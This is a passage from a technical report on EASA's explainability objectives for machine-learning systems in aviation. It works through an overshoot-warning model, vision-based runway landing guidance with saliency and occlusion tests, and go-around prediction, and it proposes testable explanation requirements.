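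Engineers can solve this problem of order by working in rounds. They train a first overshoot model, check it on validation data and compute explanations. These show that the model relies heavily on the airport, so the engineers add flights from other airports and train it again. When they find nothing more to correct, they freeze the model, test it on data that nobody has used, and compute the explanations again for the final version. The early explanations only have to help find defects, and nobody needs to rely on the model's outputs at that stage.

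However, a reviewer might accept an explanation because the model has passed assurance, and also accept that the model has no unintended behaviour because the explanation looks sensible. Each conclusion would then depend on the other, and repeating the process would not make the evidence independent.

The reviewer needs some evidence for each conclusion that does not rely on the other. This can be the model's score on unseen data and, for the explanation, an experiment on the model. For example, if the explanation for a warning is vertical speed, engineers can lower the vertical speed in the input and see whether the warning stops. The experiment works equally well on a bad model, because it checks the explanation against the model's behavior rather than real-world facts.

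Such experiments can miss part of the cause. If the model warns only when the climb is fast and the aircraft is near one particular airport, lowering the speed will stop the warning, and the engineers may never learn that the airport mattered. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues wrote that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct were still lacking. They suggested rebuilding a causal model or attaching a measure of confidence to each explanation. They also saw no guarantee that developers could produce explanations precise enough for an authority to properly understand a system's design when assessing it.

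Explanations that guide changes to the model should also come from training or validation data, so that the test set stays independent.

The ISO/IEC specification has separate headings for evaluating explanations and for how explanations help evaluate the system. EASA could make the same distinction by having applicants state whether each explanation is meant to find defects or to support reliance on the model. Only supporting reliance depends on learning assurance in the way EASA describes.

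### Whole model or single output

What EASA calls the object of the explanation comes after the needs and can be either the item that contains the model or one of the item's outputs. The applicant must specify which one it means and the requirements for each.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of claim need different evidence. For example, a global claim about the overshoot model might be that a faster climb never lowers the predicted risk. If v is the vertical speed and z stands for all the other inputs, the claim is

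h_θ(v′, z) ≥ h_θ(v, z) for all v′ > v and all z in the operational design domain

No number of explained warnings can prove this claim about the whole model, though a single pair of inputs can disprove it. A local claim, such as the reason for yesterday's warning, concerns only one set of inputs. If the requirement does not state which kind of claim it covers, an applicant could offer twenty well-explained warnings as evidence about the whole model, or an overall ranking of inputs as the reason for one warning.

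EASA's labels make the distinction less clear. It equates global with "a priori" and local with "post hoc". In research on explanations, post hoc usually describes how someone obtains an explanation, not how much it covers. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, contrasts post-hoc techniques, which people apply to a model after training, with models that are interpretable from the start. ISO/IEC define post hoc explanations in a similar way and list both global and local methods under that heading. There are thus four combinations:

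| | A person can read it from the model | An engineer obtains it by analysing the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole model | The coefficients of a short formula | A ranking of inputs by permutation importance |
| Single output | The path through a small decision tree | An approximation of the model around one input |

EASA's examples of global methods do not fit its label. For image networks, it lists visualising filters, finding the inputs that most strongly activate parts of the network, and generative methods. Engineers normally apply all three to an already trained network.

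EASA may have meant that people can explain a model before it produces any particular output, but can explain an output only afterwards. That would be consistent, but an applicant who knows the usual meaning might wrongly conclude that only inherently interpretable models can have a global explanation, which would rule out most neural networks. It would be clearer to write "whole model" or "single output" and to state separately how the engineers obtain the explanation.

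The word "item" can also mislead, because EASA uses it for the hardware or software that contains the model, which is only part of the constituent. The wrong table of aircraft codes could lie outside the item. An explanation of the item alone might then correctly state that code 47 lowered the predicted climb rate without showing that code 47 belongs to another aircraft. ISO/IEC warn that a model's input features may differ from what the user entered, because there can be several layers of processing between them. A requirement should therefore state where in the processing the explanation begins and ends.

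Some questions concern a group of outputs rather than the whole model or a single output. For example, an assessor might ask why the overshoot model gives so few warnings for one aircraft type. ISO/IEC's definition of behaviour covers such questions because it includes relationships among several decisions and statistical properties of all of them. Under EASA's two categories, the applicant has to decide where such a question belongs.

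### Methods, confidence and monitoring

Under EXP-03, the applicant identifies and documents methods "at AI/ML item and/or output level" that meet the needs found earlier. The applicant may choose either level or both, but the choice should follow from those needs. If an authority wants to know whether the model generally relies on the airport, a method that explains single warnings is not enough. EASA intends to distinguish means of compliance for the two levels, but so far it gives only what it calls illustrative examples, mostly for image recognition.

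EXP-03 is the only one of the nine objectives that actually calls for explanation methods:

| Objective | What the applicant provides | Global or local? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EXP-01 | A list of the people who need explanations | Neither |
| EXP-02 | A description of what each of them needs | Neither, but each need should point to one or both |
| EXP-03 | Explanation methods | Global, local or both |
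| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output | Neither; it concerns an output but gives no reason for it |
| EXP-05 | Monitoring of inputs against the operational design domain | Neither |
| EXP-06 | Monitoring of outputs against performance limits | Neither |
| EXP-07 | Monitoring of confidence against a specified level | Neither |
| EXP-08 | Recording of the monitoring results | Neither |
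| EXP-09 | Recording and retrieval of operational data | Neither, but it makes later local explanations possible |

The confidence indication in EXP-04 can come from measurements or from an estimate of uncertainty. Suppose the overshoot model reports a 90% risk for two flights, in one case because of vertical speed and in the other because of the airport. Engineers could not tell the two cases apart from the number alone. The number is still useful if it is calibrated, which means that about 90% of flights given that figure would overshoot. Engineers can check this only over many flights, so even a figure attached to one output needs evidence about the model as a whole. EXP-04 does not mention such a check.

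The monitoring in EXP-05 covers the range and the distribution of the inputs. Software can check the range for a single flight, since a climb at 7,000 feet per minute is outside a domain that ends at 6,000. It has to compare many flights to check the distribution. Suppose the domain description states that 2% of climbs exceed 5,000 feet per minute, and the real share has doubled to 4%. Among 200 flights, the expected count would rise from 4 to 8, but chance typically moves the count by about 2 in either direction. Among 1,000 flights, the expected count would rise from 20 to 40, and chance would typically move it by about 4. The requirement should therefore specify how many flights the monitor compares, which also determines how long a change can go unnoticed.

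All of this requires a good description of the domain. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that EASA does not specify tools or processes for meeting its objectives. They developed a table format for describing the domain and tried it on a collision-avoidance system. They report that the result was more detailed than earlier descriptions for the same use. They did not set out to meet objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09, but an EXP-05 monitor could use such a table directly.

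EXP-06 may be harder to meet. Radar shows within minutes whether a climb-rate prediction was right, but a pilot who hears an overshoot warning will usually level off in time, so the flight looks the same in the records as one where the warning was unnecessary. The records still show missed overshoots, but the applicant would need simulations or expert review to measure false alarms.

Vidot and colleagues cite four principles for explainable AI: the system should give a reason for every output, the reason should be meaningful to its audience, it should accurately reflect how the algorithm produced the output, and the system should have known limits. EXP-04 to EXP-07 broadly address the limits, and EXP-01 and EXP-02 address the audience. None of the nine objectives explicitly requires the applicant to show that an explanation is accurate. EASA includes "reliable" information in its definition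 of explainability but does not set a testable objective for it.

### Recording what happened

EXP-09 covers three uses of recorded data. Airlines and other operators use it to monitor whether people are using the system safely. The applicant uses it to look for problems such as a gradual change in the inputs. Official investigators use it to reconstruct the events before an accident. Only the last use requires memory that can survive a crash, and only if the system is on board an aircraft.

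For monitoring, EASA wants enough data to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, and to follow long-term trends. After an accident, investigators must be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. They must also be able to identify when communication between the system and its user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation.

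These recordings give investigators data they can later use to explain the model's outputs. Most fixed models give the same output for the same input, so an investigator can rerun the model on the recorded data, change one input at a time and see how the output changes. The investigator could also use a method developed after the authority approved the system. This requires the right version of the model and its tables. EASA does not list these among the recorded contents, so the applicant's configuration records would have to supply them.

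EASA also indicates which objectives an applicant must revisit for four kinds of change to an existing constituent. EXP-04 to EXP-09 apply again in all four cases, EXP-03 in three, and EXP-01 and EXP-02 in only one. It makes sense to revisit monitoring and recording each time because they depend on the particular installation, whereas the people who need explanations are less likely to change.

### Writing a requirement that someone can test

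The objectives contain no threshold for an acceptable explanation. One reason is that EASA describes explanations at both levels as a key area of research and expects better techniques to emerge. Another is that a single threshold would hardly suit both a climb-rate prediction and a runway detector. In the conference paper *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) states that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

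But without a threshold, two assessors could look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. An applicant could also try several explanation methods and submit the one with the most convincing pictures. EASA lets applicants propose their own measures and acceptable levels for generalisation and robustness, and it could do the same for explanations.

A usable requirement would then have seven parts. EXP-01 supplies the stakeholder, EXP-02 the purpose, and EASA's discussion of items and outputs the object. The content and the timing follow from its definition of explainability, which mentions suitable detail and suitable timing. The acceptance test and the evidence have to come from ordinary engineering practice. For the overshoot warning, two requirements might read as follows:

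| Part | Whole model | Single output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stakeholder | Certification engineer with training in statistics | Accident investigator, with help from the developer |
| Purpose | Detect reliance on the nearest airport | Find out why no warning sounded before an overshoot |
| Object | The constituent, version 2.1, over its whole domain | The output of the same version at the recorded time |
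| Content | The change in predicted risk when only the airport changes | Small changes to the inputs that would have triggered a warning |
| Timing | Before approval and after each retraining | Within five working days of recovering the data |
| Acceptance test | No change above 5 percentage points in 300 randomly drawn flights | A rerun reproduces the recorded output, and each listed change triggers a warning |
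| Evidence | The flights, the test program and the results | The recorded inputs, the model version and a log of the reruns |

Both tests check what the model actually does, which matters because ISO/IEC allow an explanation to express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies what affected the system's decision, while a justification only gives sufficient grounds for it, whether or not those grounds played any part. "The aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute with 600 feet to go" would justify a warning even if the model had warned because of the airport. ISO/IEC also accept that explanations for end users may favour comprehension over faithfulness. Such an explanation could hide unintended behaviour from an engineer who is looking for it, so the requirement should specify a rationale.

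ISO/IEC define another measure, behavioural accuracy, as how well the outcomes implied by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. Suppose the explanation is that the model warns when the aircraft is less than 15 seconds from its selected altitude, and this rule matches the model's decision on 970 of 1,000 flights, or 97%. This agreement is easy to measure, but it does not prove that the model uses the time remaining. If most fast climbs take place near the same few airports, a model that relies on the airport could produce nearly the same decisions. Changing only the airport distinguishes between the two possibilities.

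The engineers should substitute only airports where the other readings would be possible. If they combine a mountain airport with an altitude below its runway, the model may respond strangely to a situation that cannot occur.

The test on single outputs confirms that each listed change would have triggered a warning, but not that the list is complete. The requirement could therefore also specify which inputs the developer must vary and by how much.

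The applicant also needs to justify the limit of 5 percentage points, and can use the intended function to do so. Suppose the constituent sounds its tone when the predicted risk reaches 50%. A change of up to 5 points can then affect the warning only on flights with a predicted risk between 45% and 55%. If the applicant finds that these make up 0.4% of flights, and the test on 300 flights shows that fewer than 1% exceed the limit, the airport could determine whether the tone sounds on at most about 1.4% of flights. The applicant can compare that figure with the rate of missed and false warnings that the safety assessment allows.

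## Visual landing guidance: explaining a network that finds the runway

An engineer can probe the overshoot warning by changing one input, such as the airport, and leaving the rest alone. A camera image has no such inputs, because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, none of which represents the runway or the horizon. Explaining an image network therefore has to start with finding something in the image that people can name.

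EASA studied this problem with Daedalean, its partner in developing the W-shaped process. Their first joint project, Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), used the example of a camera system that guides a pilot to a runway, and EASA published the report in 2020. The second project added explainability and used a related system that detects other aircraft. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) survey methods for explaining image networks and assess what each could add to an approval. The project ended in 2021, so the survey covers research up to that year.

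The FAA ran its own project with Daedalean, which flew the landing system and tried two explanation methods on it. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) reports the results.

### From camera image to landing guidance

The system is meant for small aircraft that land on hard runways in daylight and good visibility. Its only external sensor is a camera that points forward. It produces guidance in four steps:

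1. Conventional software prepares the image.
2. A neural network finds the runways in it, and conventional software follows them from one image to the next. The pilot selects a runway, or the system takes it from the flight plan.
3. Software cuts out the part of the image that contains this runway. A second network describes the runway's shape in six numbers, which include the angle between its sides and the position of the vanishing point, where the two sides would meet if extended.
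4. Conventional software uses these numbers to calculate where the aircraft is relative to the runway, smooths the result over time, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the planned descent path.

This design makes explanation easier. The six numbers have a meaning, so an engineer can draw them over the image and compare them with the real runway. The fourth step is a geometric calculation, which an assessor can trace like any other code. Only the two networks need a new kind of explanation.

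Other functions monitor the camera, the image's characteristics and the system's internal health. One controls whether guidance is shown, and another signals when the pilot should abandon the landing. Another component checks whether the image falls within the operational design domain, which EASA describes with parameters such as distance, altitude, weather, brightness and contrast.

EASA puts the system at Level 1A because it gives the pilot information without suggesting an action. Failures could still be hazardous, especially if nobody notices them. Cima and colleagues class a total loss of the traffic-detection system as minor if the crew receive a warning, but hazardous if they receive none while another aircraft is a threat.

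### Weaker results on unfamiliar runways

The FAA project flew eighteen approaches over two flights in Florida in March 2021. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the system performed well and that they understood the failures. But even if all eighteen approaches had been faultless and independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails on fewer than about 15% of such approaches.

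On new recorded images of runways from the training data, the second network's errors were close to its training errors. The errors varied more and their median shifted on runways that the network had never processed. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that it had memorised some aspects of the training runways.

These figures come from the validation set, because the project collected no separate test set. EASA's annex refers to the same FAA report but describes a split into training, validation and test data.

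The team also examined the images with the largest errors. Some showed a runway so far away that it was small and blurred. Others were taken just before the aircraft crossed the start of the runway, which is outside the system's operating limits. In one case, the network's output was correct and the apparent error came from a wrong label.

A certifier can tell from all this that the network is less accurate on unfamiliar runways, but not what it memorised, which could be the painted markings, a nearby building or the shape of a hill.

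### Methods that explain the whole network

All the global methods in EASA's guidance appear in CoDANN II. That report prefers "system-level" and "output-level" to "global" and "local", out of concern that "local" would make explanations of single outputs sound less important.

**Filter visualisation** displays a network's parameters as pictures. An image network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds strongly to a particular pattern. The first layer of an aircraft detector in the report has 32 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, which a person can look through in a minute. Later layers are much harder to inspect. For example, one layer of AlexNet, an older image network, has 384 filters with 256 channels each, or 98,304 pictures of 3 by 3 pixels. A certifier who found only noise in the first layer might suspect insufficient training,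 but clean patterns would not show that the training had succeeded.

**Generative methods** create an image that produces the strongest possible response in some part of the network. If g(x) is that response to an image x, the method looks for

x* = argmax [ g(x) − R(x) ]

The term R(x) penalises unnatural images, because the result may otherwise look like noise. The search usually starts from a random image and changes it step by step. If the best possible "runway" were a row of lights with no pavement, the certifier would have found a serious fault. But the search has many solutions, and different settings lead to quite different pictures. Cima and colleagues warn that researchers tend to publish the pictures that are easiest to interpret.

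**Maximally activating inputs** are real images from the existing data that produce the strongest response. They are easy to find and always look natural. A certifier could learn, for example, that the 50 most confident runway detections all come from the same airport. But they can only reveal patterns already in the data, and Cima and colleagues think ordinary testing should have caught any errors found this way.

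Cima and colleagues regard the first two methods more as sanity checks than as explanations. They argue that learning assurance provides the better global explanation, because the data, the development process and the mathematics of generalisation together show why the system should work. They consider this explanation stronger than any global explanation of complex human decisions.

This uses the word too broadly. Two networks could have the same supporting evidence, just as they could have the same generalisation bound, and still depend on different parts of the image. A certifier therefore could not learn from the evidence whether the network relies on a hill.

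Designers can also build the network so that its internal variables have a meaning. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes this for a network that estimates an aircraft's sideways offset and rotation on a runway. Valentin, who also worked on the FAA report, points out that without meaningful intermediate variables, it is hard to verify whether a network has captured a known relationship. The proposed design separates such position variables from "style", such as the time of day or the location of the runway.

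The thesis includes tests for this separation. One fits a linear model to predict the style from the position variables, and the network passes if the model has no significant predictive power. This gives a certifier a clear pass-or-fail result for the whole network. However, a linear test can miss some links. A position variable that was lowest at noon and rose equally towards morning and evening could show no linear relationship with the time of day, even though the light affected it.

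### Methods that explain one output

**Local approximation** replaces the network with a simple model that only has to be right near one image. The best-known version, LIME, divides the image into patches and greys out random combinations of them. It records the network's output each time and fits a linear model to the results. The method looks for a simple model s that minimises

L(f, s, π) + Ω(s)

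where f is the network, L measures how far s differs from f, π gives more weight to images close to the original, and Ω measures how complicated s is. For a runway detector, the result might be

confidence ≈ 0.10 + 0.60 × (threshold markings) + 0.25 × (left edge) + 0.02 × (grass)

where each term in brackets is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is grey. The certifier would learn that the markings mattered most for this image. The applicant should also report L, because a simple model that matches the network badly explains very little.

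Cima and colleagues cite a case where LIME exposed a fault in a small classifier that LIME's inventors had trained to distinguish huskies from wolves. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on snow in the background.

**Activation visualisation** shows how strongly each filter responds to each part of an image. In the aircraft detector, one layer turns an image into 32 grids of 128 by 128 values. It's hard to imagine a pass mark for such pictures, but they can help in an investigation. If the system mistook a road for a runway, engineers could look for training images that produced similar responses and check whether the error was systematic.

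**Saliency maps** colour each part of the image by its influence on the output. The gradient method treats the network as approximately linear around an image x₀:

g(x) ≈ w(x₀)ᵀx + b, where w(x₀) = ∂g/∂x at x = x₀

Each element of w(x₀) measures how quickly the output g changes with the brightness of one pixel. Suppose g is the estimated sideways position in metres and brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the element for a pixel is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 moves the estimate by about 2 centimetres. One backward pass through the network, much like those used in training, computes the whole map.

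The gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes, so it can be misleading. For example, a detector's confidence might be min(1, a + b), where a is 1 if the left edge of the runway is visible and b is 1 if the right edge is. With both edges in view, a + b is 2 and the confidence is 1. Changing a or b slightly has no effect on the confidence, so the gradient is zero for both, even though the detector relies only on these two edges.

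Occlusion, which means covering part of the image and running the network again, is not limited to tiny changes. But it fails on the same detector if the patch hides only one edge at a time, because the other edge keeps the confidence at 1. The engineers would have to cover both edges at once to discover that they matter.

### Testing the saliency maps themselves

By 2018 there were many ways to draw saliency maps, and most people judged them by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. Cima and colleagues describe three of the checks:

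- The researchers compared the maps of a trained network with those of an untrained one. If the maps look alike, they can't reflect anything the network learned.
- They trained another network on the same images with shuffled labels. A useful map should change, because this network could only memorise the images.
- They compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

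The gradient method passed, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights larger regions. Guided backpropagation failed, although its inventors had modified the gradient method to produce better-looking maps.

Runways make this failure particularly dangerous. A runway is mostly straight, high-contrast edges, so a program that only outlined edges would highlight the runway in almost every image. An assessor would probably find the result convincing, even if the network had based its answer on a hangar.

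A map that passes these checks may still be wrong, since it can change with the network and still highlight the wrong pixels. Cima and colleagues also reproduce an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, which shows two maps of the same photograph, one for "husky" and one for "flute". Rudin argues that saliency only shows which parts of an image a network uses. For the landing system, a map could show that the left edge of the runway mattered without showing whether the network had measured its angle correctly.

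Cima and colleagues suggest four requirements for saliency maps. The first two follow from the 2018 tests, and the third is that the method must not use the correct answer. The fourth is that the maps have suitable properties on the existing data, such as being strongest around the object and weakest elsewhere.

This last requirement could lead an applicant to choose a method that hides a fault. If a network relies on a hangar, a faithful map should highlight the hangar, but the applicant would reject any method that did so. It would be safer to choose the method using networks with known faults, and only then apply it to the landing system.

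### Blurring the runway

Balduzzi and colleagues used two forms of occlusion on the second network. In the first, they moved a blurred 8-by-8-pixel square over a 128-by-128-pixel runway image. The square covers 0.4% of the image and has 12,544 possible locations. For each location, they calculated how far the aircraft's estimated position moved.

They did this for one approach each at Brno in the Czech Republic, Buochs in Switzerland and a runway in Florida. The estimates were most sensitive to the runway, especially its corners and lines, and to the horizon. As the aircraft came closer at Buochs, the estimates became more sensitive to the surroundings and less sensitive to the corners.

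In the second experiment, the team blurred either the whole image, only the runway, or everything except the runway. If the network relies on the runway, blurring it should cause errors almost as large as blurring everything. In almost all cases, blurring the runway did cause much larger errors than blurring the background. The team marked some periods for further examination:

| Runway | Length of recorded approach | Vertical guidance: seconds before the runway | Sideways guidance: seconds before the runway |
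| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brno | about 84 s | 34 to 26 | None |
| Buochs | about 108 s | 90 to 75 | 53 to 43 |
| Florida | about 58 s | 58 to 38 | None |

In Florida, the marked period covers the first third of the approach, which seems long for an exception. The report presents the results as graphs and sets no limit on the effect of the background, so an assessor could not tell whether the network passed.

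The network can sometimes be right to use the background. All lines parallel to the runway share its vanishing point, so the edge of a taxiway may contain useful information. The horizon helps too, although a mountain ridge could hide it. Reliance on the precision approach path indicator (PAPI), a set of lights beside the runway that show pilots whether they are too high or too low, would be more worrying. A network that relied on these lights would lack that input at an airfield without them. Where the lights were present, the pilot could no longer use them as an independent check on the network's guidance.

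Balduzzi and colleagues chose blur over black patches because black would take the image further from anything in the training data. But a blurred runway in a sharp landscape is also unnatural, so some of the added error may come from how unusual the image is.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Cima and colleagues compare explanation methods to a statistical test. Engineers start by assuming that the model uses its data in a way that does not fit the operating conditions, then collect evidence until they can reject that assumption.

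For the landing system, the evidence is far from sufficient. Even if the three runways had been drawn at random and none had shown a problem, up to 63% of all runways could still have one, at 95% confidence. The team would need 59 randomly drawn runways without a problem to bring this figure below 5%, and the result would cover only problems that the method can detect.

A single odd result, on the other hand, can start an investigation. Daedalean's aircraft detector once identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. It may have done so because the training images showed a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a triangular part that resembles a cone. Cima and colleagues think explanation methods could have helped explain such an error.

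A sceptic could reply that good data management would prevent these faults anyway. Cima and colleagues make a similar point about a story, which they call folklore, of a tank detector that had learned to recognise the time of day instead of tanks. Their data requirements would have prevented this, because the developers would have needed pictures with and without tanks at every time of day.

That works only for conditions somebody has thought to list. Time of day is an obvious one, but few people would list the shape of a rotor mounting. An explanation does not depend on the list, because it starts from the trained network.

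### Four requirements for the landing system

EXP-03 leaves the choice of method to the applicant, so the applicant needs a way to show that the choice was good enough. The requirements below are illustrative, including all their numbers, and come from neither EASA nor Daedalean. The first two concern the whole model:

| Part | For the developer | For the authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stakeholder | Engineer who trains the second network | Certification engineer |
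| Purpose | Find reliance on the scenery | Check that guidance does not depend on the PAPI lights |
| Object | The second network over its whole domain | The constituent, from camera image to displayed guidance, over its whole domain |
| Content | Change in estimated sideways position after blurring the scenery, with the runway and horizon left sharp | Change in vertical guidance after removing the lights from the image or changing their colours |
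| Timing | After each training | Before approval and after each retraining |
| Acceptance test | On each of 59 runways absent from the training data, blurring the scenery has less than a fifth of the effect of blurring the runway | No change above 0.1° in 300 images, each from a different, randomly drawn approach |
| Evidence | The images, the program and results for each runway | The original and edited images and the results |

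If all 59 runways pass, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runways would fail. The limit of one fifth is a judgement, so the developer should set it before seeing any results. The authority's limit is easier to justify, because 0.1° corresponds to about 3 metres of height at one nautical mile, which the applicant can compare with the error the safety assessment allows.

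The other two requirements concern single outputs:

| Part | For the investigator | For the pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stakeholder | Accident investigator, with help from the developer | Pilot flying the approach |
| Purpose | Find which parts of the image led to a wrong position | Notice guidance towards the wrong surface |
| Object | The second network's output at the recorded time | The guidance now on the display |
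| Content | A saliency map for that output | The camera picture with an outline of the detected runway |
| Timing | Within ten working days of recovering the data | With every update, at most half a second old |
| Acceptance test | A rerun reproduces the output. Blurring the top 5% of the map changes it more than blurring random patches of equal area in at least 95 of 100 draws | In 59 simulated approaches with the outline on a taxiway, each with a different pilot, every pilot rejects the guidance within five seconds |
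| Evidence | The recorded image, the model version and a log of the reruns | Recordings of the simulator sessions |

The investigator's requirement affects what the system has to record. At three bytes per pixel, a runway image of 128 by 128 pixels takes about 49 kilobytes. The traffic-detection camera produces 12-megapixel images, which would take 36 megabytes each without compression. Recording only the small images would take little storage, but if the first network chose the wrong part of the full image, the investigator could not find out why.

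Pilots who rejected all guidance would pass the pilot's test. The sessions should therefore also include approaches with a correct outline, and the requirement should limit how often pilots reject it.

A picture of this kind lets the pilot check the result without explaining how the network reached it. Cima and colleagues call an enlarged picture of a detected aircraft a clear proof of a correct detection. An outlined runway proves less, because the pilot can miss small errors in the outline. If the near end of the runway is 20 pixels wide and the software calculates distance from that width, an error of one pixel would be almost invisible but would change the estimate by about 5%, or 150 metres at 3 kilometres. The pilot can therefore use the outline to spot a wrong runway, but needs the system's uncertainty figures to judge the distance.

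The requirement would also change the safety assessment. Cima and colleagues classify a misleading picture in the traffic-detection system as a minor failure because they assume the crew can do without it. If the landing system relied on the picture to reveal a wrong runway, a frozen or misplaced picture would be more serious.

A missed object is harder to explain than a detected one. A pilot who is landing expects a runway and will notice if no outline appears, but with traffic detection, an empty display could mean either that the sky is empty or that the system has missed an aircraft. Cima and colleagues suggest showing where the confidence was highest, even if it was below the detection threshold. That might help an investigator, but a pilot would have to check many faint marks where there is no aircraft.

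### Where approval stands

Traffic detection has come closer to approval than landing guidance. According to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, an account from the supplier's side, the avionics manufacturer Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate for PilotEye, the traffic-detection system it was developing with Daedalean. This type of certificate permits a change to an existing aircraft type. EASA was to validate the approval at the same time.

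The expected approval date for PilotEye has slipped. Graham Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025. By June 2025, the authorities had completed two of four planned audits and the target was the end of the year, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025). In October 2025, the American pilots' association AOPA reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. Whether PilotEye has since been approved is unconfirmed.

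AIN reports that the system has assurance level C, the highest at which EASA currently accepts supervised learning in aircraft. Both the traffic and the landing system can contribute to hazardous failures, which normally call for level B. Independent backups or the rules for smaller aircraft can justify a lower level. The public version of CoDANN II leaves out the section that assigns the levels, so outsiders cannot check the argument for them.

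Development of the landing system has continued. Daedalean tested a visual positioning and landing system with the helicopter manufacturer Leonardo, which had not yet decided which of its aircraft would suit the technology, according to AIN's *AI and sensors set boost situational awareness* (2025). Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told the journalist Alex Scerri that a Bell OH-58 helicopter had later flown a circuit of 70 nautical miles without satellite navigation, finishing with optical landing guidance.

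## Go-around prediction: when the overall ranking hides the reason for one alert

Many aviation models use tables with named columns, such as ground speed, wind and time of day, instead of camera images. An explanation of such a model can state how much each column contributed to an output. Researchers in SafeOPS, a European project that finished its technical work in 2022, produced such explanations for a model that predicts go-arounds, in which pilots abandon a landing and climb away for another attempt. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European Union partnership for air traffic research, lists the Technical University of Munich, the Spanish research institute Innaxis, the German air traffic control provider DFS and two airlines among the project's partners.

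### A warning for the tower

Pilots go around on roughly three in a thousand approaches. The manoeuvre is routine, but at a busy airport the controller may have just cleared another aircraft to take off between two arrivals. If the second arrival then goes around, it and the departing aircraft climb close together, sometimes on conflicting routes. Pilots put flying the aircraft before calling the tower, so the controller may find out late if cloud hides the aircraft.

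Hernández, Beller and colleagues (2022), in *Time in Advance Go-Around Predictions for Decision Support in Air Traffic Management*, describe a model that estimates the probability of a go-around when the aircraft is 8, 6, 4 and 2 nautical miles from the runway. The experts they consulted considered 4 miles the most important point because it is the last at which a controller can change plans, for example by holding the departing aircraft on the ground. An aircraft flying at 135 knots covers those 4 miles in about 107 seconds.

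Precision is the share of alerts followed by a go-around, and recall is the share of go-arounds that the model predicts. Controllers would rather have exact information than a probability they don't know how to act on. SafeOPS therefore aimed for a precision of 90% and accepted a recall of about 20%.

### Data and results

The team calculated up to 152 features for each approach from routine airport weather reports and the position signals that aircraft broadcast. These features describe the aircraft's speed, height and alignment at half-mile intervals, the weather, recent traffic, and details such as the callsign and the week of the year. An algorithm labelled an approach as a go-around if the aircraft started to climb and gain speed. The team predicted go-arounds with LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and trained a separate model for each distance at Munich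 and at Frankfurt.

Hernández, Argerich and Beller (2022), in *Human interpretability framework for the selected user stories*, tested the models on a fifth of the approaches. That fifth contained about 129 go-arounds at Munich and 247 at Frankfurt, so the published rates correspond to these counts:

| Distance | Munich: go-arounds predicted | Munich: false alerts | Munich: precision | Frankfurt: go-arounds predicted | Frankfurt: false alerts | Frankfurt: precision |
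| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 miles | 44 (34%) | 6 | 88% | 100 (40%) | 13 | 88% |
| 4 miles | 27 (21%) | 4 | 87% | 62 (25%) | 6 | 91% |
| 6 miles | 10 (8%) | 1 | 91% | 51 (21%) | 14 | 78% |
| 8 miles | 7 (5%) | 3 | 70% | 37 (15%) | 4 | 90% |

The Munich model gave only four false alerts at 4 miles in about 45,000 approaches. But it gave only 31 alerts in total, so its true precision could be between about 70% and 96%, at 95% confidence. Most go-arounds still happen without a warning, and some cannot be predicted from these data, which do not show, for example, whether a vehicle is blocking the runway.

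Earlier attempts had far more false alerts. *On the Statistics and Predictability of Go-Arounds* (2011) found that an alert system would have to be on much of the time to catch most go-arounds. Figuet et al. (2020) predicted half of the go-arounds on one runway at Zurich with a false positive rate below 7%, measured as a share of all landings. With almost 250,000 landings and 715 go-arounds, that rate allows about 17,500 false alerts for 358 correct ones, so only 2% of alerts would be right. The 7% false positive rate in the conference paper by Hernández and colleagues is instead the share of alerts that were false. A requirement for false alerts should therefore state whether the percentage is of landings or of alerts.

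### Errors in the training data

The conference paper reports better results than the table above. At 2 miles, the models predicted 54% of go-arounds at Munich and 63% at Frankfurt. The team later found errors in the data behind these figures. A noisy sensor signal sometimes gave the wrong runway or landing time, and the software had merged some flights that used the same callsign on the same day. After the corrections, the number of go-arounds at Munich fell from 773 to 646, even though the data now contained more approaches.

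Hernández and colleagues think the errors had produced abnormal flights labelled as go-arounds, which the old model identified correctly. Some of the old model's success probably came from recognising faulty data, although the team also changed the features and how it split the data.

In the conference paper, explanations of the model trained on the faulty data gave high importance to ground speed and vertical speed, which seemed reasonable. The team found the errors by reviewing the results and exploring the data. This supports EASA's view that learning assurance has to come first. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm et al., 2022) names data quality requirements as the project's most important unfinished task.

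### What controllers did with the alerts

*Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the alerts with five controllers in a simple simulation of Munich. The researchers programmed the alerts in advance instead of running the model. In each run, one aircraft was waiting to take off between two arrivals, and the second arrival either went around or landed.

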